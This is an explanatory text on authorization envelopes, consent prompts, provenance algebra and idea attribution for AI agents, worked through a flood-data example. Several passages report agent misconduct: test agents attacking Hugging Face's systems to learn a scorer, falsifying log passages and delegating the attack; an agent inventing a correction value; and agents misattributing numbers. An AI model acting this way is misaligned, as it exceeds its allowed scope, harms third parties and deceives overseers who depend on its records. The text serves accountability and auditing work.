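Software can check part of the intent if it is written in a structured form. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization envelope for a structured statement of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation that a task allows. The envelope for Maria's job, with an added limit on deletions, might look like this.

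```
intent        "Clean the readings for my flood study. I'll check
              the table before anyone else sees it."
operations    read, write
objects       gauge folder, clean folder
recipients    maria@example.edu only
deletions     at most 2% of readings
ends          18:00, or when Maria accepts the table
sub-agents    one level
```

The `recipients` line prevents Analyst from publishing the table, and the `ends` line prevents Planner from running until October. The `deletions` line stops Analyst from following the notes file if more than 2% of the readings are above three metres. If only 1% are, the line allows the deletion, although those readings may matter most for a flood study.

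Rich Authorization Requests, an existing OAuth extension, can carry structured details for a particular transaction, but somebody still has to write them. A system called PAuth can derive them from a description like Maria's, but Surapani and colleagues caution that it can be unclear how to divide a task into parts and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the person intended. Some expectations will never fit into a list of such details. Bucci and Lu suggest expressing some of them as preferences that participants are expected to honour, and strictly enforcing only the limits whose violation would be serious.

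### Asking the person at consequential steps

The other way to answer the objection is to ask Maria. If Planner has to get her approval before it publishes anything, nobody needs to guess afterwards whether she would have agreed. Her signed answer replaces the fourth claim with a fact about what she did.

CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) makes this possible when Maria isn't at her computer. The agent sends a request to the login provider, which sends a prompt to her phone and issues a token once she approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that such consent can keep up with autonomous agents. If Planner made 400 tool calls and Maria spent 15 seconds approving each one, she would spend 100 minutes on a job she had delegated to save time.

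She would probably stop reading long before that. She might also give Planner one of the broad "remember my approval" grants that Surapani and colleagues warn about, which would bring back the problem of the permission to "share results". With too few requests, she may be asked only when an irreversible transaction is already prepared. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval for high-risk acts such as payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and narrow tokens with logging for low-risk reading.

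The prompt's contents also affect what Maria's approval proves. Surapani and colleagues want it to show the operation, the destination, the data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the delegated scope. The person should be able to narrow or edit the request as well as accept or refuse it. If Maria sees only "Allow this action?", her signature proves little more than the original grant did. The record should therefore include what the screen displayed. Even then, she may have tapped "yes" without thinking. Bucci and Lu note that people are less likely to question an automated recommendation when it is complex or arrives quickly.

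This burden is justified for publication and large deletions, but limits and later inspection are better for the hundreds of small steps in a cleaning job.

### Acts with no valid authorization

Sometimes the first or second claim is false. Analyst may act outside its scope, use a withdrawn or forged grant, or follow instructions from another agent that had no authority to pass on. A service should refuse such requests, but some will get through, and the records then have to describe an act that nobody authorized.

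The easiest mistake is to fill in a person's name automatically. If the recorder writes `on_behalf_of maria@example.edu` in every action record because Maria started the job, it will also attribute to her the acts that exceeded her grant. Separate fields for who started the job and who authorized each act would avoid this.

```
job started by   maria@example.edu
performed by     analyst-7f3a
authorized by    no valid grant found
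checked          scope of del-1, revocation list of 14:20
```

"No valid grant found" is deliberately weaker than "unauthorized", because a valid grant may exist in a log that the investigator hasn't seen. If the investigator has the complete grant and the act is clearly outside it, they can record that instead. Who is then accountable for the act is a separate question.

Missing links of this kind are probably common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They consider a call with valid credentials but no link to a sponsor more dangerous than a call without credentials, because the former looks legitimate.

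### Attribution after the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

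On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with a test run. At first, nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were likely responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

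The two companies made the connection by comparing what each had found. The credentials alone would have misled them, because those belonged to Hugging Face users who hadn't made the requests. If somebody used a stolen key, Maria's university and the water agency would have to compare records in the same way.

Later reports reconstructed much more. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning. From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack.

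The datasets used for the reconstruction missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the timestamps may be slightly wrong because the researchers had to reconstruct them. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some passages, for example by showing a different command from the one that ran. METR found falsification only on a small scale, but it shows why investigators can't rely on an agent's own log.

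The agents also delegated work to each other. METR estimates that one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed parts of its assignments on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that originated with this agent. Even if an investigator traced every one of these assignments accurately, the chain would lead back to an agent that no person had authorized to organize an attack, so the assignments gave the other agents no authority either.

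OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began. In a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the act took place in June but wasn't discovered until August, and the government wasn't notified until September. These dates indicate how long records may have to last. If the university deleted its logs after 30 days, a discovery two months after the act would come too late to compare them with anyone else's. And an organization that hasn't been notified has no particular reason to preserve its own logs.

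### A boundary for judging the act

Bucci and Lu list several uses for a reconstructed chain, including comparing the authority an agent exercised with the authority somebody granted. The comparison works even if the agent ignored the grant completely. If Maria allowed Analyst to write to one folder and it wrote to another, the investigator can establish the breach without knowing whether a hidden instruction, a bug or a bad guess caused it.

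The reports on the July attack also show that judging an act differs from explaining it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside those tasks. The reports agree less about the motive. OpenAI's July statement described the models as trying to obtain test solutions, and its August technical report also described agents looking for solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked.

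A signed grant listing the systems the agents could use would have given both companies an exact boundary for judging the attack. It wouldn't have settled the disagreement about motive. To examine that, METR had to read what the agents wrote while they worked.

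## How can data made by an agent be traced to its sources?

An authorization chain leads from an act back to a person. Surapani and colleagues use a delegation graph to record who holds authority and who passed it on, and a separate information graph to record where content, such as the numbers in Maria's table, came from and where it can flow. Authority should only shrink as it passes from Maria to Planner to Analyst, but new content can come in at any step, from a web page, a memory file or a tool's output.

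Database researchers began working on how to trace data to its sources long before today's AI agents existed. In *Data Provenance*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) warned that the origin of data typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform a database. Their paper *Why and Where* (2001) distinguished between the source data that influenced a result's existence and the places in the source that the result's data came from.

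### One row of Analyst's table

One row of the cleaned table gives a value of 2.27 metres for gauge 7 at 06:00 on 3 March. Two sensors at this gauge both recorded 2.31 metres, in readings r1 and r2. Analyst subtracted a correction c of 4 centimetres from each reading and merged the two identical results into one row. The correction should have come from a calibration list, but the list had no entry for gauge 7, so Analyst made up the value.

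Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain three kinds of provenance that a database can compute for such a row.

| Kind | What it records | For this row |
|---|---|---|
| where-provenance | the places from which the database copied a value | "gauge 7" came from the station column of r1 and r2; 2.27 has none, because it is the result of a calculation |
| why-provenance | the sets of input records that are each enough to produce the row | {r1, c} and {r2, c} |
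| how-provenance | how the inputs combine to produce the row | r1·c + r2·c |

An older method, lineage, would list all three inputs in one set, {r1, r2, c}, so a reader couldn't tell that either reading would be enough without the other.

The formula in the last line follows *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007). A dot connects inputs that the row needs together, and a plus sign separates alternatives. The formula obeys the rules of school algebra, without subtraction. Replacing an input with 0 shows what happens if that input is bad.

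```
the record          r1·c + r2·c  =  (r1 + r2)·c
without r1          0·c  + r2·c  =  r2·c          the row survives
without c           r1·0 + r2·0  =  0             the row is lost
```

Without r1, the second sensor still supports the row. Without c, the row has no support, and Analyst invented c, so the university should withdraw the row even though both readings are genuine.

The formula can also show mistakes that don't appear in the sets used in why-provenance. If Analyst's script had applied the correction to r1 twice, the first term would be r1·c², but the set would still be {r1, c}.

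Green and colleagues showed that several older database calculations, including one for probabilities, are special cases of this algebra. Suppose each of the two readings is sound with probability 0.9, the correction is right with probability 0.8, and the three are independent. If the dot means "and" and the plus sign means "or", the row has sound support with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.792. Treating the symbols as ordinary multiplication and addition would give 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.44, which is too large to be a probability. The addition double-counts the cases where both readings are sound.

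Provenance also depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues describe two queries that return the same list of travel agencies and phone numbers. One copies the agency's name from a table of agencies and the other copies it from a table of tours, so the name has a different where-provenance in each. Two agents could likewise write different scripts that produce identical tables, and a record of the table alone wouldn't show which inputs each script used.

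The 2007 algebra covers selecting, joining and merging records, but not queries that need a form of subtraction, such as "every reading except those from sensors on the broken list". Cleaning jobs often include such steps. *TOKI* (2026), which applies this kind of algebra to the memory of AI agents, cites later work on how far provenance can extend to queries with subtraction.

### What happens when a language model does the cleaning

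The formula for the row is available only if ordinary software did the calculation. Suppose that Analyst instead pastes 500 readings, the notes file and its instructions into one prompt, and the model replies with a cleaned table. The record shows that everything in the prompt went in. It doesn't show which part mattered for which row, so the only safe formula is the same for every row, with n for the notes and i for the instructions:

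```
r1·r2·r3· ... ·r500·n·i
```

If any reading is faulty, this formula becomes 0 and every row in the table is lost, including rows about other gauges. Nobody would accept that in practice, but the record provides no basis for keeping some rows and dropping others. The formula also has no plus signs, because a single call doesn't show whether the model would have produced the same row from less input. And if the model made up the 4 centimetres, the formula has no letter for them.

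According to *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), earlier methods narrow down the inputs by selecting the most relevant pieces of the prompt. They judge relevance by similarity, by the model's word probabilities or by a second model's scores. But why-provenance requires inputs that are enough to produce the answer, and a relevant piece may not be. The paper's system, BLIP, is meant to provide verifiable provenance for a single model call. Extending it to longer workflows is future work.

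A simpler precaution is to have the model write a cleaning script, and then to run the script on the readings, so that the model doesn't handle the values directly. The database algebra applies to that run, and the invented 4 centimetres appear in the script as a constant, where a reader can find them and ask about their source. The script still depends on the whole prompt, but checking one script is easier than checking 500 rows. This doesn't help when the model has to interpret the material itself, for example to extract flood dates from old newspaper reports.

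### PROV-AGENT

When a model call is unavoidable, the record should at least show what went into it and what its output affected. Some agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but usually apart from the records of the surrounding work. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds classes to the PROV vocabulary so that both can be recorded in one graph.

| Class | What it stands for | In Analyst's run |
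|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | the agent | analyst-7f3a |
| `AgentTool` | one execution of a tool by the agent | filling one gap in the readings |
| `AIModelInvocation` | one call to a model | the call made to fill that gap |
| `AIModel` | the model's name, provider and settings | model-4.2 |
| `Prompt` and `ResponseData` | the text sent and the text returned | the readings on either side of the gap; the suggested value |
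| `Task` | an ordinary computing step | removing duplicates |
| `DomainData` | the data that the work is about | the readings and the table |
| `SchedulingData` and `TelemetryData` | where a step ran and what resources it took | server 12; its processor use |

In the graph, the model call `used` the prompt and the model and generated the response, which is attributed to the agent. Another PROV relation, `wasInformedBy`, connects the tool's execution to the model call it relied on.

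Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source program that collects provenance while a workflow runs. It works in five steps.

1. When the server that offers the agent's tools starts, the program creates an `AIAgent` with an identifier and a name.
2. A programmer adds the line `@flowcept_agent_tool` above each function that the agent may use as a tool. Every time the function runs, Flowcept records its inputs and outputs as an `AgentTool` execution.
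3. The programmer also puts the language model inside a wrapper called `FlowceptLLM`, which passes each prompt on to the model and keeps a copy of the prompt, the response and the model's settings.
4. Flowcept links the tool's execution to the model call.
5. A central service converts the records from all the machines into one format and stores them in a database.

For Analyst's gap-filling tool, the code could be as short as this. The two helper functions are invented.

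```
@flowcept_agent_tool
def fill_gap(before, after):
    llm = FlowceptLLM(ChatOpenAI(model="gpt-4o"))
    response = llm.invoke(write_prompt(before, after))
    return read_value(response)
```

If the programmer forgets the wrapper, the graph still shows the tool's inputs and outputs but not the model call between them.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part layer by layer while sensors collect data. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts how different settings would affect the next layer, and an evaluation step scores them. An agent then uses GPT-4o to choose a setting based on the scores, its earlier decisions and guidance from users. The graph for layer 2 looks roughly like this, with arrows showing the direction of data flow.

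```
sensor data 2 -> physics model 2 -> control result 2 -> evaluation 2 -> scores 2

control result 2, scores 2, decision 1 -> agent tool 2 -> decision 2
decision 2 -> agent tool 3 -> decision 3 -> ...
```

A print can have thousands of layers, and one bad decision may affect all the later ones. Souza and colleagues give five queries that the graph can answer:

- What is the complete history of a decision, back to the first input?
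- What did the agent decide for layer 2, which scores did it have, and what reasons did the model give?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- Which later steps did a decision influence?
- Where did erroneous data originate, and how did they spread?

The last two queries return more than was asked for. Each decision is an input to the agent's next choice, so a forward search from layer 2 returns every later layer, even if the model ignored the earlier decision each time. The second query relies on the model's own explanation for the reasons behind a decision.

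Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it demonstrates these queries without any measurements. They didn't report how much the recording slows a workflow, how much storage it needs or how many events it misses. They also didn't plant known errors and count how often the queries led to the right source. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the real one. PROV-AGENT is a convincing design for the graph, but the evaluation doesn't yet show that people find errors faster with it.

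### Real numbers in the wrong place

Even a complete graph of the computing steps can't help if the agent writes the wrong number in its report. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. Nine AI agents each had to write a follow-up to each of fifteen recent papers in the physical and computational sciences, and the files from every run were published. A language model judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

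People tend to call such failures fabrication. To find out whether the unsupported numbers were invented, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had human annotators check 256 numbers from 18 submissions against the agents' own files and give each number one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| traceable | the files give this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| wrong source | the value is in the files, but only for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
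| not found | nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| not a claim | a setting, or an error in extracting the number | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values attached to the wrong quantity. That share falls to 81% after correcting for the sample's design, which deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. In one case, an agent reported a computing overhead of 1.57, but the only matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. In another, the agent credited its new method with a result from the method it was meant to outperform.

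The same two errors could occur in Maria's table. Suppose it lists 1.80 metres for gauge 7 on 4 March. If no sensor recorded 1.80 and no calculation produced it, Analyst fabricated the value. If gauge 9 recorded it that morning, Analyst misattributed a real reading. Searching the raw data for 1.80 would expose the fabrication but not the misattribution, because the search would find gauge 9's reading. A hash would also miss the misattribution, since the file from gauge 9 is intact. Detecting it requires a record that links this cell of the table to a particular reading.

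The six numbers with no source weren't necessarily fabricated. Some were quoted from earlier publications, and agents appear to have calculated others while writing and not saved the calculations.

### A checker for numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that looks for the right source as well as the right value. It collects every number from the agent's result files together with the words around it, such as a column header. For each number in the paper, it finds the entries with the same value after rounding and scores the overlap in wording:

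```
                        words in common
score = --------------------------------------------------
        √(distinct words in both) × √(words in the claim)
```

If the claim has four distinct words around it, the entry has three, and they share two, there are five distinct words in total. The score is then 2 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.45, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, each slightly above or below the reported value. If the files contain a dense grid of similar results, a decoy may score as well as the reported one, in which case the checker doesn't certify the number. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38, and certified the number because no decoy scored as well. Another paper reported 0.1000 for an experiment. That value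 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it.

Leaving out the 45 items that weren't claims, the results for the other 211 were as follows.

| Test | Share of the 158 traceable numbers accepted | Share of the 53 unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| the value appears anywhere in the result files | 100% | 94% |
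| Claude Opus 5.5, given the evidence the annotators saw | 95% | 36% |
| the checker | 49% | 13% |

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. In eight submissions not used to develop it, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. But the checker certified only about half of the traceable numbers in the sample, and only about a third after correction for the sample's make-up. In the same eight submissions, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were traceable, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of an error. The checker is best used to certify what it can, leaving the rest for people to examine.

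The validation has some weaknesses. The annotators didn't see the checker's verdicts, but they did see the three entries its search ranked highest, which may have biased them towards the same verdicts. Both annotators were members of the research team. They agreed well on the 48 numbers that both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. All the papers come from one benchmark, so the 81% may not hold for other agents or fields.

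Across 99 submissions, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent and 63% from another, but only 8 to 17% from each of the remaining seven. The benchmark's judge had scored one of the seven, based on Claude Opus 5.5, almost as high as the second OpenAI agent. The judge examines only a few headline numbers in each paper, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that this agent reported those correctly while many of its other numbers were hard to trace.

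They advise developers to have the agent insert values directly from its result files instead of retyping them. If Maria's report takes each number from a named cell of the table, each number is already linked to its source, and nobody has to search for it. Analyst could still name the wrong cell, but a reader could see which one it had used.

### When agents remember and share data

A bad row can spread further if an agent saves it for later jobs. Suppose Analyst writes "sensors at gauge 7 read 4 cm too high" in its notes file, without mentioning that it invented the figure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a remembered item may later support a claim, shape a plan or change another memory. Mapper, which shares the notes file, might treat the note as fact and correct its own data by 4 cm.

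*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a note's content survives while the information about its source is lost. Later programs then can't determine whether the note was a measurement, a user's preference, the model's own inference or an official rule. Checking the note's wording afterwards can't recover the source information that an earlier step discarded.

Ordinary software sometimes causes the loss of provenance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar lessons to save space. The merging step rebuilt each lesson's description from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance that wasn't on the list. This removed the count of how many earlier cases supported a lesson, which a later step needed to choose between lessons, and a label that a different team relied on. The developers now compare the total support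 before and after each merge. If the model leaves out a lesson, they keep that lesson in its original words.

Labels can also disappear when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs. A cautious response is to distrust everything derived from untrusted material, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that this could keep an agent from doing much of its useful work.

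These accounts show how labels get lost, but not how often. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this with the Provenance Preservation Rate, the share of claims that pass five checks at one stage. Whenever an agent passes on a claim, software checks the output's format and the claim's support status, source, evidence and list of previous steps.

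Small losses at each stage can add up to a large loss overall. If five agents in a row each preserved 95% of the labels and the losses were independent, only about 77% would survive (0.95⁵). The checks also compare the output with the labels the agent received, so a label that was already wrong would pass.

### ContextNest

A shared store can keep the labels outside the agents, where an agent can't remove them by paraphrasing. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose agent approves a supplier under an outdated risk policy. The search system holds both the old and new versions, and nobody has recorded which one the agent read.

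ContextNest keeps every version of a document, with its author, time and number. Each version has a hash that also depends on the versions before it, so a change to an old version breaks all the later hashes. Checkpoints record which versions were current across the whole store. An agent can request the latest table or the one from a particular checkpoint:

```
contextnest://river/gauge-table        latest published version
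contextnest://river/gauge-table@41     version at checkpoint 41
```

Every time an agent reads a document, the store logs the version and the checkpoint. It can also require a second person to approve a document before agents may use it, even if the author can approve other people's work. If the university used this setting, someone other than the author would have to approve the correction for gauge 7 before other agents could rely on it.

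Sulpovar and colleagues compared ContextNest with BM25, a common keyword search, on 30 questions designed to bring up outdated documents. With ContextNest, the model gave acceptable answers 97% of the time and read only about a third as much text as with BM25. The keyword search led to acceptable answers 90 to 93% of the time, a difference of one or two answers. In a second test, on an artificial collection of 1,060 documents, a search by similarity of meaning returned different documents for the same query in 80% of cases, while ContextNest's selection rules and the keyword search always returned the same ones. An auditor reconstructing what an agent read would therefore do better to use a log than to rerun the search. Sulpovar works for the company PromptOwl, so independent tests would be useful.

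The store doesn't protect against a reviewer who approves false information, and like a transparency log, it needs an outside witness. Sulpovar and colleagues define traceability as a record of exactly the context that "informed" an output, but the store's log of what agents read can show only which documents an agent received. The record of a prompt has the same limitation.

### Sending a correction after the data

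Suppose the university discovers in May that Analyst invented c. It should mark c as invalid but keep its entry, because people who used c need to find out what was wrong. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses a suitable rule in its analysis of agent memory: every stored item has a permanent identifier, and rewriting or merging an item creates a new item. With a record of each item's parents, the university can then find everything that depended on c.

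If the how-provenance is available, the university can calculate the consequences. Green and colleagues' slides from 2007 already list the spread of deletions and decisions about trust as the reasons for their interest in provenance. Suppose the other laboratory used a river model m to make a forecast f from Maria's row w, and could have derived the same forecast from a satellite measurement s.

```
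w = r1·c + r2·c
f = w·m + s·m

without c:   w = 0     f = s·m
```

Maria's row is lost, but the forecast still has support from the satellite measurement. The algebra only determines what still has support, so if the water agency later supplies the right correction, somebody has to calculate the new water level and run the forecast again.

When a model call comes between c and a result, the formula is too coarse. It is better to separate results that have lost their support from results that somebody should recheck, because deleting everything downstream would destroy good work and leaving it all alone would keep errors in use. For example, somebody should recheck a forecast from a language model that had the whole table in its prompt.

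The university also has to notify the people who hold copies. A ContextNest link to the latest version leads to the corrected table the next time an agent uses it. A link to checkpoint 41 still leads to the old table, which an auditor needs but a forecaster doesn't. The other laboratory should store the checkpoint link as a record of what it used, and check the latest version before it uses the table again. If it downloaded a plain file, the university may not know that the copy exists. A public page that lists withdrawn tables by hash would let any holder check an exact copy, but not an edited one.

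An error is harder to correct once a model has been trained on it. A list of each model's training files can show which models were trained on the bad row in Maria's table. Removing the row keeps it out of future training sets but doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer could retrain that model, which would hardly be worth the cost for one water level, or give it the corrected value when it answers questions about the river.

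The dam hypothesis also came from the table, so it needs rechecking. If Analyst applied its invented correction only once a week, for instance to readings taken after a regular inspection, the correction could have caused the weekly dip.

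## When is an idea the agent's own?

New readings and a correct calibration could show whether the river really dips once a week, but not whether the dam hypothesis was Analyst's idea. The university can trace a water level by looking for the number in the sensor files, but an idea has no fixed form to look for.

Analyst wrote that the level dips once a week because of how an upstream dam releases water. A hydrologist might have written in 2006 that "reservoir operation imposes a seven-day cycle on flow at downstream stations". The two sentences make the same claim in almost entirely different words, so a search for one would miss the other.

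People also reach the same idea independently, so even a close resemblance between two ideas doesn't prove that one came from the other. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that set out much the same theory of natural selection that Darwin had worked on for about twenty years but hadn't published. Darwin's friends could show that he had it first because he had described it in an essay in 1844 and a letter in 1857.

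A question can also contain part of its answer. If Maria had asked, "Does anything upstream happen once a week?", she would have supplied the weekly period and the idea of looking upstream, and Analyst would have added only the dam.

### What a record has to fix first

Tracing an idea's origin requires a record that identifies the claim, its first recorded statement and the material available when that statement was made.

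It is hard to decide how much detail to include in the claim. "Dams change the level of rivers downstream" is common knowledge, but "The Sunday dips at gauge 7 occur because the dam holds back water at weekends" may never have been stated before. Almost any idea will turn out to be old if the record contains only the broad version, and new if it contains only the narrowest. A sensible choice is to record the version that somebody wants credit for or that the next user relies on, split into parts that could have come from different places.

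Analyst had the idea by the time of its first recorded statement, but may have had it earlier. Mapper may also have mentioned a dam in their shared notes before either of them told Planner. The material available to the agent includes everything it had read, the request it was working on and its model's training data. The record could look like this, with invented values.

```
claim             the water level dips once a week because of
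                  how an upstream dam releases water
  part a          the level dips once a week
  part b          an upstream dam causes the dip
first statement   analyst-7f3a, 15 March 2026, 14:06, hash 31ac...
request           int-1, "Clean the river-gauge readings."
material read     readings; header of the gauge file; notes file N-3
within reach      other files in the gauge folder (no access recorded)
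model             model-4.2 (vendor holds the list of training data)
earlier           none in N-3 or Planner's messages;
  statements      literature not searched
```

The files Analyst could open need their own line because the log may be missing an access. If one of those files describes the dam, somebody should check whether Analyst opened it.

### Four meanings of "originated with the agent"

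People who say that an idea originated with an agent may mean any of these:

1. The idea was first in the exchange. The agent stated it before the person or any other agent on the same job did.
2. The idea depended on the agent and would not have arisen without it.
3. The idea was absent from the agent's sources. Nothing available to the agent contained it.
4. The idea was new to the world. Nobody had had it before.

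The record above is enough to establish that the dam hypothesis had not come up earlier in the exchange, because Maria's request, Planner's messages and the notes file don't mention a dam.

To decide whether the hypothesis depended on Analyst, we have to ask what would have happened without Analyst. Maria might have plotted the cleaned table and noticed the dip herself. If Planner had started another copy of ResearchAgent, that copy might have suggested a dam too. We therefore have to specify what we are imagining removed (this instance, this model or all agents) and how much time others would have to come up with the idea, since somebody would probably have thought of the dam within fifty years.

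The university can partly check the third meaning in a few minutes by reading the file header. The gauge readings show the dip but include no information about a dam. Only the vendor can search the training data, and a search for Analyst's wording would miss the hydrologist's wording. Researchers are developing methods to measure what influenced a model's output, but the first thing needed is a list of the training data.

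One earlier paper would be enough to show that the hypothesis wasn't new to the world, but no search can prove that it was, because an earlier version may appear only in someone's drafts, letters or talks. A careful recorder would therefore write "no earlier statement found", with the date and the places searched.

An idea that is new to the world must also be absent from the agent's sources and first in the exchange, but an idea can meet both of those conditions without being new to the world. Whether the idea depended on the agent is a separate question, since another laboratory might have been about to reach the same new idea. The table applies the four meanings to the dam hypothesis and three variants.

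| Case | First in the exchange? | Dependent on the agent? | Absent from its sources? | New to the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam hypothesis as recorded | yes | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Rediscovery: a hydrologist published it in 2006, but neither Analyst nor its model had the paper | yes | for Maria's report, perhaps; for hydrology, no | yes | no |
| Recombination: the header mentions a dam, the training data explain that power dams release less water at weekends, and Analyst connects both with the dip | yes | depends on who else had the parts | the whole, yes; the parts, no | possibly |
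| Leading prompt: Maria asks whether a dam could cause a weekly dip | no | no | no | no |

It is hard to tell whether Analyst rediscovered the 2006 paper's claim or recalled it from its training data, because the transcript could look the same either way.

Even if every idea is made of older ones, an agent that recombines them can add a claim that none of its sources made. Analyst did this. Its idea as a whole could be wrong even if every part is right, for example if the dam in the header releases the same amount of water every day. The record can show that Analyst added a claim only if it lists the whole and the parts separately.

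Leading prompts are rarely as obvious as the one in the table. If Maria asks Analyst to look for weekly patterns, she has supplied part of the first half of the claim, but not the part about the dam. A "yes" under "first in the exchange" would then give Analyst too much credit, and a "no" too little.

### Anthropic's account of the enzyme discovery

A real dispute over these meanings began on 23 September 2026. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

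The system is found in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene is next to both a gene for a partner protein and an array, a stretch of DNA where a sequence repeats at regular intervals. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind much of modern gene editing, has a similar layout. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

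According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified one of the three parts, the enzyme. The company said that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the other two, the array and the partner protein, as features of the system.

The search went roughly as follows.

1. The scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports. They supplied five known examples, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a reprint of a New York Times article.
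2. About 950 agents searched a database of 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins for 21 hours. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that the scientists had told them to look for undescribed partner genes beside the enzymes, but hadn't mentioned repeats.
3. The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these down to 20.
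4. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just in front of the genes for one unusual group of enzymes. This agent loaded the DNA as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and reported that it could see an array of repeats.
5. The agent counted the repeats and measured their spacing. It also searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions before the candidate went to the scientists, as Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* describes.

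People did more after that. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's technical report, in which the search ran "without human intervention" but its authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's announcement had described the scientists' involvement as only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude "mostly, though not entirely" found the system. These accounts agree about the array, which an agent reported during the search, but disagree about the analysis that followed.

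Anthropic also ran the whole search ten more times. According to SMARTmania, the agents nearly always found the same group of enzymes, but they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes, so they missed the array every time. When the team put that sequence into the context of its most capable models, the models recognized the array in at least 90% of trials. Finding the array therefore depended mainly on whether an agent decided to read that DNA.

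### Mestre's account and Anthropic's reply

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The group, which calls the system "jumbotrons", had not yet published its findings.

The Irish Times reports that Mestre told the New York Times he first came across the enzymes in 2022. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, filed a patent in 2023 that included the enzymes and listed him as a co-inventor. He and his colleagues had known about the repeats for more than a year and had analysed data from a 2022 experiment on the RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages. Anthropic's scientists used the same data as evidence and said that Claude had retrieved the data independently.

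During this work, Mestre used Claude for many tasks and gave it drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the jumbotrons. The New York Times reviewed Slack messages, figures and other material documenting his research and conversations with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had talked with Mestre about the systems for years and that many people in the field knew about them. His remark is evidence of how long Mestre had been interested in the systems, but it doesn't show whether those people knew about the array or only the enzymes.

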